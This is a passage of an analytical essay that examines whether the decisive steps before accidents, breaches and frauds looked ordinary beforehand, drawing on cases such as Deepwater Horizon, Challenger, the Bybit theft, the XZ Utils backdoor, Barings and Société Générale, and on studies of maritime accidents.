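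The use of the pump seems easier to recognise as a problem than the wire. The NTSB called it "inappropriate", as The Maritime Executive noted, and a technical supervisor told investigators that using the pump to fuel a generator would have been unacceptable, but denied knowing about it. If that is true, the people who ran the pump every day saw as ordinary an arrangement that the supervisor would have recognised as plainly wrong. But anyone responsible for the ship had an obvious reason to say these things after the accident, and prosecutors allege that Synergy knew about the arrangement.

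For the bridge, the decisive step was an omission. Its owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, never assessed its vulnerability to ship strikes, as a national association of highway officials recommended. The NTSB did the calculation itself in *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) and found a risk of collapse almost 30 times the association's threshold for important bridges. Doing the calculation earlier would have revealed the danger. But there was no particular day when someone proposed skipping it, so a reviewer who checked the authority's actions one by one would have had nothing to question.

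### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. Earlier that evening the crew had tested whether the well was sealed. The readings indicated that it was not, but the people in charge decided that the test had succeeded. The main account is *Deep Water* (2011), the report of a commission that President Obama appointed.

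The weight of the drilling mud had been holding back the oil and gas. Before leaving the well, the crew had to replace much of this mud with lighter seawater, so they needed to know whether the cement at the bottom would hold by itself. In a *negative pressure test*, the crew replaces some of the mud, releases the pressure in the drill pipe, closes the pipe and waits. The pressure stays at zero in a sealed well, so if it climbs, fluid is probably pushing in from outside.

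On the first attempt the crew could not get the pressure below 266 pounds per square inch, and it jumped to 1,262 when they closed the pipe. They noticed fluid leaking past a seal higher up, tightened the seal and tried again. The pressure fell to zero on the second and third attempts, but then climbed to 773 on the second and 1,400 on the third.

Tightening the seal was a sensible response to the first result, but it could not explain the third. According to survivors, Jason Anderson, one of the rig's drilling supervisors, attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy mud above the seal pressed on the fluid below it. Anderson died in the explosion, so there is no account from him directly. The commission's investigators found that such an effect could not explain the reading.

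BP's representatives on the rig then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a separate pipe that led to the same fluid in the well. The kill line stayed at zero for 30 minutes while the drill pipe remained at 1,400. The two pressures should have matched, so the difference meant something was wrong with the well or the test. At about 8 p.m. the group accepted the zero reading and disregarded the 1,400. The crew went back to replacing mud with seawater, and the first explosion came less than two hours later.

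Accepting the test is the clearest decisive step, because the crew would not have removed the rest of the mud from a well they believed was leaking. The step was also recognisably dangerous, because the crew had set up the test to detect a leak and the pressure reading had indicated one three times. A colleague recalled that Wyman Wheeler, another drilling supervisor, was convinced that something wasn't right, but Wheeler's shift ended and others finished the test.

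An engineer in Houston also spotted the contradiction, from the two readings alone. Carl Barbier, the federal judge who decided the civil case, wrote in his 2014 findings that one of BP's representatives called the engineer at 8:52 p.m., nearly an hour before the explosion. When the engineer heard about the readings, he replied that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. The representative said he was satisfied with the test, and neither of them stopped the work.

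No rule barred the crew from accepting the result. The commission found that neither BP nor Transocean, the rig's owner, had a standard procedure for running or interpreting the test, and that federal regulations did not require one. The crew had no doubt accepted many negative pressure tests before, but a test with 1,400 pounds of pressure on one pipe and zero on the other is a different kind of test, and nobody involved seems to have been able to point to an earlier case like it that had ended well.

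There were also warnings about earlier steps. Before the job, Halliburton, the cement contractor, had laboratory results suggesting that the cement mixture would be unstable. Its computer model also indicated that the steel pipe needed 21 centralisers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. BP used six. The commission could not say whether more centralisers would have prevented the blowout, so this much-criticised choice may not have been a decisive step.

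### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, and hot gas leaked through. Years of flights with damaged O-rings had led NASA to treat some damage as acceptable. The evening before the launch is a separate matter, because engineers objected to this particular launch and gave a reason.

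Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings and make them seal the joint too slowly. The forecast for the night was well below freezing. In a telephone conference with NASA that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. NASA officials attacked the reasoning, and one said he was "appalled" by the recommendation.

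Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend launching, and Thiokol sent NASA a signed recommendation.

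Thiokol's reversal of its recommendation was a decisive step on almost any version of the test, since NASA officials said they would not have launched against the company's advice. It also faced the strongest objection in any of the four cases, because specialists in the part that failed had warned about this launch, for the right reason, about half a day before it.

The presidential commission led by William Rogers found in 1986 that the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it, or that its engineers still opposed the launch after their managers changed their minds. The officials also lacked the recent history of trouble with the joint. They saw a contractor's approval, as they had before other flights. The launch looked ordinary to them because the people between them and the engineers had not passed the objection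 on.

The other signs were mixed. In 1985 NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the O-ring problem, but a manager had waived it before each flight since, so another waiver in January gave little information about this launch. The shuttle had returned safely from all 24 earlier flights, but none had launched in nearly such cold weather. Anyone who described the step as a launch in that cold would have found no safe precedent.

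The engineers recognised the danger but could not show it convincingly. They had seen bad leakage past an O-ring on the coldest flight, at 53 degrees, but also on a flight at 75 degrees. This suggested to NASA's managers that temperature made little difference. The discussion had covered only flights with damage. The pattern became much clearer when the Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had O-ring damage, compared with 3 of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above.

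Everyone on the call could in principle have had those figures that night. Disaster files encourage a similar mistake, because they leave out the times when the same conditions ended well. The commission had the advantage of already knowing that the O-rings had failed, so it knew which graph to draw. Even the complete graph would not have predicted a disaster with any certainty, because every flight with damage had returned safely.

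### Famous cases and missing evidence

These four accidents are not a random sample, so the fraction of their decisive steps that looked ordinary would not tell us how common such steps are in accidents generally. Challenger is famous partly because managers overruled engineers who turned out to be right. The Dali drew attention partly because a single wire seemed too small to cause such a large collapse. Accidents with neither an ignored warning nor a surprising detail are less likely to become standard examples, however common they are.

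An investigator's purpose also affects which steps a report includes. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) announced 74 findings and 50 recommendations. An agency that has to recommend changes will look for steps that somebody could have taken differently and warnings that somebody could have heeded. That is a good way to prevent the next accident, but it may make decisive steps look more recognisable than they were.

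The Reagan National investigation partly answers Perrow's complaint that nobody studies the same conditions without an accident, because its radar data include thousands of encounters that ended safely. But Homendy told Congress there is no standard measure of when two aircraft are too close, which makes it hard to compare airports. A regulator who had seen Reagan National's figures before the accident would have wanted to know whether other busy airports had similar ones.

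Investigators also know the outcome. The alert 26 seconds before the collision stands out in the timeline because a collision followed, but for the controller it was one of several alerts in less than twenty minutes. Investigators can reduce this problem by recovering what was on the screen and audible on the radio, as the NTSB did, but they cannot forget the outcome when they judge how a competent person would have read the screen. Witnesses know the outcome too, and some are concerned about their reputations or criminal charges.

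Barry Strauch, a psychologist who investigated accidents for the NTSB, argued in *Decision Errors and Accidents* (2016) that investigators have been inconsistent about examining decisions. Some reconstruct what an operator knew and which options the operator considered, while others record only the error. At Reagan National, investigators could interview the controller within days and replay his radio calls. The worker who fitted the label band on the Dali did so about ten years before anyone had a reason to ask about it. The lack of a recorded doubt is therefore even weaker evidence in the Dali's case that the worker had none.

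## What single security breaches and frauds show

Unlike an accident, a breach or fraud usually involves somebody who wants the decisive step to go through and who may work hard to make it look ordinary. How well the disguise works depends on what the person approving the step could have seen. There may be *no sign*, because nothing visible in advance separates the step from harmless ones. The sign may be *out of view*, in context the approver lacks. Or it may be *dismissed*, meaning that somebody sees it and explains it away. More information would help an approver only when the sign is out of view. The same step can fall under different headings for different people.

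### Three signatures at Bybit

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit was moving funds from a cold wallet, kept offline for safety, to one it used more regularly. NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that at least three people had to approve the transfer through a web service called Safe. They saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but their approvals gave the thieves control of the cold wallet.

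Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign the transfer, using a Safe web page whose code the thieves had altered. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said afterwards that the web address was genuine and the page had shown the correct destination and transaction data. Nothing on the page would have warned him, and there is no record of an objection or an alarm. Bybit had presumably made many such transfers safely.

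The real transaction did reach the signers' hardware wallets, the small devices that hold the keys. An expert interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers approved it without checking the full details there. But such devices often display a complicated transaction only as a string of code, which a signer needs a separate tool to translate, so the warning sign was on the devices but not in plain view.

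Requiring three signatures also gave Bybit less protection than it might seem. If each signer overlooks a false transfer one time in ten, and they work from separate displays, all three will overlook it about one time in a thousand. But signers who all trust the same falsified page will overlook it together, and adding a fourth would not help. Bybit would have gained more by having one of the three check the transaction without relying on that page.

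An earlier decisive step happened at Safe, where somebody tricked a developer earlier that month, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. An interim forensic report, described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), concluded that the attackers had probably taken over that developer's computer. Safe was better placed than Bybit to notice the altered page because it could have compared the code on its website with the code it had written, though it had to do so before the theft. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the theft. Investigators confirmed what it had been from copies saved by a web browser.

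Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recalls that two weeks before the theft, someone at a conference asked one of the security firm's staff whether 2025 would bring a billion-dollar theft. He answered that if it did, the cause would be "an operational security issue" and not a flaw in a blockchain program. His forecast was good, but it would not have helped a signer decide which transfer to refuse. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits thought the attackers had probably compromised the signers' own devices, so even specialists who knew about the theft were at first wrong about where to look for the sign.

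### Half a second in XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux. In early 2024, a contributor using the name Jia Tan released two new versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to get into other people's computers. bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor* says Jia Tan had spent nearly two years doing useful work on the project and earning the right to change its code. According to a 2024 blog post on bentsukun.ch, the program was worth attacking because several Linux distributors had modified their remote-login software in a way that made it load part of XZ.

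For a distributor, the decisive step was adopting the new release, which distributors do constantly for thousands of programs. This release came from a familiar contributor through the usual channel. Jia Tan's previous contributions had caused no known trouble, but Jia Tan had probably made them to gain trust, so they were much weaker evidence of safety than an honest contributor's record would have been.

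Some of the evidence was public, though few people would have looked at it. Andres Freund, the engineer who found the backdoor, told the oss-sec mailing list that one part of it was in the packaged release but not in the online repository where other developers read the code. Anyone who compared the two would have found the extra line, but on its own it might not have worried them, because packaged releases often contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks.

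Freund found the backdoor by accident. In a comment under LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he explains that he was measuring small differences in software speed and wanted little else running on the computer. He noticed that failed login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time, then remembered an odd error in some automated tests a few weeks earlier, after a software update. In his post to the oss-sec mailing list, he reported that starting the login program took about half a second with the backdoor active and about a hundredth of a second without it, a delay he had not noticed when logging in himself.

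The test error meant little to Freund until he could connect it to the slow logins. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences", and he told the mailing list that he was not a security researcher. Jia Tan had prepared for people who might read the code. Freund was an outsider, but because he was timing the code, an unusual interest, he was better placed to notice the problem than the people who approved the release.

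The discovery of the XZ backdoor is encouraging, but it happened only because the backdoor caused a slowdown that somebody investigated. A backdoor that caused no slowdown might still be in use somewhere, and it would be missing from any collection of cases. We therefore can't infer from XZ how often malicious updates are detected.

### The alerts at Target

In November and December 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers and up to 70 million other customer records from the American retailer Target. Staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee reconstructed the attack in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), using press reports and outside experts because Target had not finished its own investigation.

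| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 12 | The attackers enter Target's network, reportedly with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor |
| About November 28 | Target's antivirus software detects malicious behaviour involving one server |
| November 30 | The attackers install a program on that server to send out stolen data, and a second security product raises alerts |
| December 2 | The data begins to leave. The attackers update their program around midnight, which sets off more alerts |
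| December 12 | The Justice Department contacts Target about the breach |
| December 15 | Target removes most of the malicious software |

The step to examine is Target's lack of response to the November 30 alerts, whether deliberate or not. If staff had acted on the alerts within a day, they could have stopped the theft before any card data left the network. They had also chosen not to let the software delete suspicious programs automatically.

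The attackers who breached Target's network tried to make their activity look ordinary by disguising their program as a commercial product for managing computers and sending the data out during the day, when the network was busy. The detection software still raised an alert, but with only the generic label "malware.binary". The Senate Commerce Committee staff thought Target's employees could have taken it for a false alarm if the system raised alerts often.

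Nobody has published how often such alerts were false alarms, so we can't say how badly the staff erred. Even among many false alarms, this alert might have stood out to someone comparing the alerts from two separate products, because both had pointed to the same server within a few days.

Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told a Senate hearing that the company was re-examining "the judgments that were made at that time", according to Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014). His wording suggests that employees considered the evidence of the breach but dismissed it as something that could wait. Mulligan added that the company was reviewing those judgments "with the benefit of hindsight".

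Even in hindsight, experts disagreed about the malware. An executive at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated". Because they disagreed this much afterward, their judgments are a poor guide to how obvious the attack was beforehand.

Before the alerts, Target's own security staff had reportedly expressed misgivings about the checkout system, and Visa had twice warned retailers that year about this type of malware. But Target had also passed an audit of its card security in September. No employee could have known from any of this which alert to open on November 30, so those who received the alerts were still the best placed to act.

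### Account 88888 at Barings

The London bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 because Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, lost money betting on share indexes. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* puts the final loss at £927 million. Leeson had hidden the losses in an account numbered 88888.

Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*, which draws on the findings of inspectors in Singapore, dates the opening of the account to July 3, 1992, almost as soon as the office began trading as a full member of the local exchange. It was officially an error account, which traders use to hold mistaken trades until someone sorts them out, so opening one was unremarkable. But the inspectors found that Leeson's positions in it were large from the outset.

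Leeson thought they would be easy to find, and at first he was "not expecting to survive more than two days", as Treasury Today quotes him. After two days without discovery, he grew confident that nobody would notice after a thousand. Leeson has told this story many times, and it makes Barings look foolish, so it deserves some caution. But in his account, he grew confident as the reviewers did, by repeating something and seeing no harm come of it.

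The bank's own decisive steps were its payments to Singapore. An exchange requires deposits, called *margin*, from anyone with open trades. When Leeson needed money for margin, he told the London office that clients had placed the trades, and the London office sent it. Paying margin is routine for a bank with an office on a futures exchange. An approver could not tell that these payments were different without knowing whose trades they covered.

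The bank had that information. A report commissioned by Singapore's government found that details of the margin calls went to Baring Securities every day for three years, according to WatersTechnology's *Report Reveals Baring's Contac System Delivered Details Of Leeson's Trades*. But a document quoted by The Independent says that staff and directors in Singapore believed 88888 was a London account, while nobody reported it to London. People in each office could assume that somebody in the other was watching it. The Independent also reported that Leeson told staff to shred one copy of the account's statements and gave the auditors false information. The sign was hidden partly by the way Barings had organised its work and partly by Leeson himself.

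In January 1995 an official at the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings about a $100 million margin shortfall in account 88888. According to The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*, the official complained that nobody at the firm could explain the account while Leeson was away. He also suspected that Barings was financing a customer's trades itself, against the exchange's rules. He had identified the right account and was close to the right explanation.

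In London, Barings' treasurer was also becoming worried about sums that did not match, and decided to visit Singapore on February 6. A week later, 13 days before the bank failed, its head of risk control told a management committee that a separate $75 million discrepancy was an "operational error", according to The Independent.

These late dismissals may not have been decisive. Evidence given to investigators suggested that Barings was already insolvent at the end of 1994. If so, a proper answer to the exchange's letter would have come too late to save the bank. It would still have saved a great deal of money, since most of the losses came in 1995.

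Inquiries disagreed about how far Leeson had deceived the managers and how far they had failed to look. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (1995), Lord Eatwell listed the causes given by the official British inquiry, which included Leeson's concealment and "a total management failure at Barings". The trade press article *Barings Report Attacks 'Institutional Incompetence'* described the Singapore report as much blunter than earlier inquiries. Drummond (2002), in *Living in a fool's paradise*, says that no one had the least suspicion that a catastrophe was coming, despite clear signs of wrongdoing. That is compatible with the exchange's letter and the treasurer's worry, because both concerned an account that did not add up, and people could notice that without thinking the bank was about to fail.

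### Seventy-four alerts at Société Générale

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had bet €49 billion on rising share indexes. Closing the bets cost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting his hidden profits from the year before. *Mission Green* (2008), a report published by the bank's inspectors, gives an unusually detailed account of what staff had noticed beforehand.

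Kerviel's job involved trades that largely offset each other. He took real positions in one direction and entered fake trades in the other, so the bank's systems showed little overall risk. He cancelled the fake trades before anyone had to confirm or settle them. The inspectors found 947 such trades, along with other false entries that hid his profits and losses.

They also searched the bank's emails for alerts, meaning exchanges in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades, and found 74. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 indirectly linked, and 10 had no established link. The table groups the alerts by the check that produced them.

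| Check | Alerts | Directly linked | Why it did not expose the fraud earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading-desk records against back-office records | 10 | 9 | Staff followed procedure but did not test Kerviel's answers |
| Trading-desk records against the accounts | 13 | 12 | Staff accepted unlikely explanations, and managers did not react when told |
| Details of trades as entered | 6 | 3 | Staff followed procedure but did not test Kerviel's answers |
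| Records held by clearers, subsidiaries and settlement staff | 4 | 4 | Staff were satisfied once the discrepancy was gone |
| Brokers' fees | 1 | 1 | Staff checked only that the fees matched the invoices |
| Trades between companies in the group | 5 | 5 | Staff accepted that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Changes in account balances | 7 | 0 | Staff checked only that other internal data explained the balances |
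| Limits on market risk | 25 | 2 | Staff blamed recurring problems with recording trades |
| Exposure to individual counterparties | 2 | 2 | Staff did not try to understand Kerviel's explanation |
| Capital required by regulators | 1 | 1 | This alert led to the discovery |

The exact number of alerts depends on what counts as one. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), issued three months earlier, listed 75. A difference of one alert does not change the main finding.

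Many of these alerts looked unusual. One invented trade had a maturity date on a Saturday. Another had a face value of €7 billion and a placeholder instead of the other party's name. In June 2007 an accountant found two earnings discrepancies, of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion. Someone saw each of these signs and dismissed it, usually after asking Kerviel about it and accepting his answer.

The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had failed to follow procedure in handling the alerts. Procedure generally required them to resolve a discrepancy, and Kerviel did this for them by cancelling or changing the trade. When that was not enough, he sometimes produced evidence, including seven forged emails. He also varied his methods so that he seldom faced the same person twice. The alerts on the inspectors' list came from 29 employees, apart from one that Kerviel set off himself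 by querying his brokers' fees. Even so, one employee raised seven alerts in 2007, six of them about invented trades. Each time the problem went away, which must have made the next one look more routine.

The alert that exposed the fraud began in the same way. On January 7, 2008, a risk report showed a very large exposure to one counterparty. An employee asked Kerviel about it the next day and later admitted that she had not understood his explanation. Kerviel cancelled the trades on January 9, and the risk staff closed the matter on January 10.

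But accounting staff had received a copy of the data on January 8 to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold. Their calculation on January 15 still included the trades, because Kerviel could not cancel them in the copy. Several people questioned him, didn't understand his answers and passed the problem to their managers. When Kerviel learned that the problem was the lack of a collateral agreement with the counterparty, he said the counterparty was actually a different bank. On Friday, January 18, a manager suggested calling that bank, and the call the next day showed that the trades did not exist.

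These trades were no easier to recognise than the earlier ones, but this time somebody called and asked a person who had no reason to protect Kerviel. The bank could presumably have done the same after many of the 39 directly linked alerts.

Two outside organisations had also come close to discovering the fraud. In November 2007 the futures exchange Eurex sent questions about Kerviel's trading, one of which mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. The bank's compliance staff passed on Kerviel's explanations. That month, Société Générale's brokerage subsidiary Fimat began examining the surge in business at a desk Kerviel used. Its investigators suggested contacting the parent bank, but Fimat's managers thought it was too early.

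Another sign went unseen because the bank had no check on cancelled or modified trades. Traders cancel trades for innocent reasons, so a single cancellation means little, but a list showing hundreds by one person would have been remarkable.

One weakness of the inspectors' account is that it comes from the bank, which had an interest in showing that a lone trader had deceived conscientious staff. The inspectors severely criticised Kerviel's managers but concluded that they had not known about the size or method of the fraud. Kerviel always maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied. Mediapart's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate* describes a later report that appears to cast doubt on his direct superior's account, because there had been so many alerts in 2007. If any manager did know, some of the alerts were correctly understood.

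The other weakness is that nobody has published the number of alerts about a typical trader. Seventy-four may not be unusual, since a trader with a complicated business might generate dozens a year. The inspectors searched the bank's trading activities for people who had used techniques or shown warning signs similar to Kerviel's, and 315 employees needed a closer look. None had used his methods. Treating a match as proof of fraud would therefore have been wrong about 315 times and right once, although the criteria could still help an investigator decide whom to call.

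### What an adversary changes

The four signs give a different picture in each case, partly because the step that somebody had to approve was different.

| Case and step | Objection | Rule broken | Alarm | Earlier safe repeats | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit: signing the transfer | None known | None known | None known | Many transfers | Out of view |
| XZ Utils: adopting the release | None known | None visible | None recognised as such | Many contributions, probably made to win trust | Out of view |
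| Target: leaving the alerts | General worries about the checkout system | None clear | Several, from two products | Unknown number of false alarms | Dismissed |
| Barings: sending the margin | From the exchange, late | Suspected by the exchange | Sums that did not match | Many payments | Out of view, later dismissed |
| Société Générale: closing an alert | Questions from Eurex | Seldom by control staff | 74 alerts | Dozens of closed alerts | Dismissed, with the overall pattern out of view |

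None of the five cases belongs in the "no sign" category. This is partly a selection effect, since a fraud or backdoor that left no trace might never have been discovered. Selection matters less for the Bybit theft, because the loss of $1.5 billion would have been noticed however well the thieves had disguised the transfer.

A disguised step should also leave a trace because it still has to do the harmful thing. The Bybit transaction had to transfer control of the wallet, so the data that the signers approved had to include that instruction. Leeson's losses had to be paid with real money. A culprit can falsify the displays and documents that reviewers are known to use, but would find it much harder to falsify every record that the step affects.

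An adversary therefore mostly moves the warning sign out of the approver's view, so the step may look more ordinary than it would in an accident. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had a gauge that contradicted their conclusion, while Bybit's signers saw a page on which everything looked correct. A sign can also be out of view unintentionally, as when NASA's senior officials never heard about the engineers' objections to launching Challenger. An adversary, however, may move the sign again once somebody starts looking, as Kerviel did when he named a new counterparty within days of learning what was wrong with the old one.

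The theory of deliberate disguise predicted no visible breaches and no alarms. Bybit fits that prediction well, but Société Générale hardly does. One of Kerviel's trades had a Saturday maturity date, though he had every reason to avoid one, and his position was so large that it caused anomalies in a dozen records. Perhaps frauds that grow for years become harder to disguise than thefts that take a few minutes. Five cases can't establish this, but it would explain why Société Générale's staff had far more evidence of trouble than Bybit's signers did.

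Follow-up questions also work differently in fraud than in engineering. An engineer who doubts a pressure reading from a well can check it by repeating the test. When control staff asked Kerviel for more detail, he gave them more false detail, which made their files look more complete. If the person proposing a step may be dishonest, a second explanation from that person adds little, and a short answer from someone independent can be more useful than either explanation.

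The approver was seldom the best placed to notice something wrong, because the approver is the person a culprit has most reason to deceive. The people who did notice were usually doing other work, such as timing software, calculating capital or checking margin at an exchange, and most of them lacked the authority or context to stop anything. The Singapore exchange could see an unexplained shortfall but not Barings' books, so it had to write to Barings for an explanation. Nobody has counted how many similar letters exchanges send to firms that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

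## Counts across many accidents, breaches and frauds

To find out how often the decisive step looks ordinary, researchers need many cases classified by the same rules, not just a handful of famous disasters. They have done this for ships, banks and company accounts, but most studies counted something else, such as broken rules or executives' intentions.

### A hundred accidents at sea

Wagenaar and Groeneweg (1987) give the most direct answer in *Accidents at sea*. They analysed 100 shipping accidents and concluded that the human errors involved were not recognisable as errors before the accident happened. They therefore expected little from campaigns to make crews more motivated or more aware of safety. A sailor trying to avoid errors still has to be able to tell which actions are errors.

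Wagenaar and Groeneweg attributed accidents to highly complex coincidences, which would explain why experience doesn't teach crews what is dangerous. In an invented example, an officer takes a shortcut that causes a collision only when there is fog, the radar has failed and a fishing boat is crossing ahead. If each condition occurs independently on one voyage in ten, all three coincide on one in a thousand. An officer who takes the shortcut on ten voyages a year for thirty years has about a 74 percent chance of never colliding.

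Coders who know that a ship was lost tend to see the crew's errors as more obvious than they were. Wagenaar and Groeneweg concluded that the errors were not obvious, so hindsight bias is unlikely to explain their finding. But the finding depends on who was supposed to recognise the errors, and the pair's advice about motivation and awareness concerns the people who made them. A manager ashore with the logs of a hundred voyages might have noticed a bad habit that looked normal to everyone aboard, just as years of radar data showed the danger near Reagan National.

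*Hazard Analysis* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia of workplace safety, cites Wagenaar and Groeneweg and makes the stronger claim that, in accidents generally, the employees involved "could not possibly have foreseen the accident", however preventable it looks afterwards. Even if that is true, they might still have recognised the step as dangerous. The engineer in Houston did not predict the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but he noticed that the two pressure readings could not both be right.

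The same article describes a way to look for danger without waiting for accidents. A company asks its employees yes-or-no questions about 11 kinds of underlying weakness, such as poor design, maintenance or communication, with 20 questions on each. One question is whether, in the past three months, the employee went to a meeting that turned out to be cancelled. The company then compares its scores with the industry average. Firms without accidents answer the questions too, so the scores include a comparison group, which accident files lack. But the scores measure latent conditions, so a company that learns its communication is poor still doesn't know which specific actions to stop.

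### Broken rules that had become routine

Counts of rule-breaking seem to contradict Wagenaar and Groeneweg, since anyone who knows a rule can recognise a breach when they see it. *Searching for the Root Causes of Maritime Casualties* (Barnett, 2005) describes Uchida's review of 173 Japanese records of accidents involving the management of ships' engines. Uchida attributed as many as 45 percent of them to violations on board. Another 13 percent came from knowledge-based mistakes, which people make when they have to think through an unfamiliar problem, and 9 percent from skill-based mistakes, such as lapses of attention in routine work. Violations were about twice as common as these two kinds of mistake combined. Organisational failures ashore accounted for 7.5 percent.

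But "violation" covers very different behaviour. Barnett reproduces a chart from the UK P&I Club, a ship insurer, that distinguishes sabotage, thrill-seeking and one-off improvisation from routine violations, which are habitual departures from required practice. The chart describes routine violations as "almost invisible until there is an accident". Uchida's 45 percent includes every kind of violation, so it is an upper limit on the share of these accidents that involved a breach that would have looked unusual to a shipmate.

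*Human factors at sea*, a smaller study by Macrae, shows what routine violations look like in practice. Macrae randomly sampled 15 groundings and 15 collisions from reports the Australian Transport Safety Bureau produced between 1995 and 2000, then coded each report with two published methods. One method traces an accident back to conditions in the organisation, and the other links each error to its immediate causes.

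All 15 groundings happened in channels leading into or out of a port, where safety depended heavily on the pilot. Pilots have to prepare a detailed plan for each passage, but in 81.9 percent of the planning failures the plan was incomplete or missing. In the rest the plan was wrong, almost always because of missing or outdated charts. The 81.9 percent corresponds to 9 of 11 planning failures, so reclassifying one would change it by about nine points.

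Macrae thought the pilots routinely ran risks without consciously deciding to, because they knew their local channels well, had little time and worked from superficial plans. The evidence that this was routine is anecdotal, from remarks in the accident reports, but it fits how rarely anything went wrong. The bureau investigated 41 groundings between 1991 and 2001, while pilots at a busy port can make that many passages in a week. Even if all 41 ships had grounded at one such port, only about 1 passage in 500 would have ended in an investigated grounding.

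Anyone who asked for the passage plan before departure would have seen that it was incomplete, which was a breach. But a reviewer could not have used that breach to tell which ship was about to run aground, since pilots may have left the plan incomplete just as often on safe passages.

A poor plan was never enough by itself to cause a grounding. Macrae attributed 8 of the 15 groundings to a planning failure combined with one or two other problems, such as poor communication on the bridge or a mistake about the ship's position. The plan was prepared before these other problems arose. A reviewer could still have insisted on a complete plan for every passage, without predicting which one would need it.

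### The 80 percent figure

Writers on shipping safety often say that human error is behind about 80 percent of accidents, but they don't all mean the same thing. Barnett cites Baker and McCafferty's review of accident databases from five countries, which found that human error was a dominant factor in 80 to 85 percent of maritime accidents. Rothblum, Wheal and colleagues (2002), in *Human Factors in Incident Investigation and Analysis*, say that at least 80 percent of offshore and maritime incidents, including near misses, involve human error. Macrae gives a similar figure, but as a share of causes rather than accidents. For example, an accident with four mechanical causes and one human cause involves human error, but only a fifth of its causes are human.

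*A holistic view of maritime navigation accidents and risk indicators* reports that Wrobel searched the published literature in 2021 and could not find where the 80 percent figure came from. The paper also reports that most studies use "human error" as a catch-all without defining it further. Even a precise figure would not help much here, because accepting the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon and fitting a label band badly on the Dali were both human errors, yet the first was far easier to recognise.

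More detailed categories have a different weakness, because the results depend on the list a coder starts with. Baker and McCafferty classified the causes in 150 accident reports from the Australian bureau's website. They assigned 30 percent to a "risk" group, 27.5 percent to situational awareness, 24.5 percent to management and 15 percent to causes other than human error. Macrae used reports from the same bureau and found that the most common immediate cause of groundings was planning, at 30.3 percent. Baker and McCafferty had no group for planning, so they could not count planning failures separately. Some of the difference may also come from the choice of accidents.

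One of Barnett's examples shows how hard it can be to choose a category. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles off course. About an hour after it left Bermuda, its satellite navigation had stopped receiving position data, probably because of a loose cable, and begun estimating the position instead. The autopilot followed these estimates for 34 hours without correcting for wind or current, and nobody on the bridge noticed.

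Barnett writes that the whole team had come to accept relying on one source of information, although this departed from normal watchkeeping. That sounds like a routine violation. The NTSB blamed the officers' reliance on automation, the company's training, the design of the system and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. A coder could reasonably call the accident a violation, a knowledge-based mistake or an organisational failure. The error was recognisable, because the officers could have discovered it with the radar or by looking for buoys, but steering by the satellite system looked ordinary to all of them.

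Near misses could provide many more cases to code. Rothblum and colleagues cite an estimate of about 600 near misses for every accident and say that the two have the same causes. If so, researchers could learn which errors recur without waiting for accidents. But the same errors would precede both harmless outcomes and disasters, so it would be hard to tell in advance which error would matter. Near misses, like other incidents, also enter the record only if somebody notices them.

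### Insiders with permission

Some thefts and acts of sabotage are committed by insiders, people whose jobs give them access to the system they misuse. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 such incidents, involving 26 insiders, in American banking and finance between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen involved fraud, four the theft of intellectual property and four sabotage. The researchers came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They used court records, investigative reports, news articles and interviews to answer several hundred questions about each case, working backward from the harm to the moment when the insider first had the idea.

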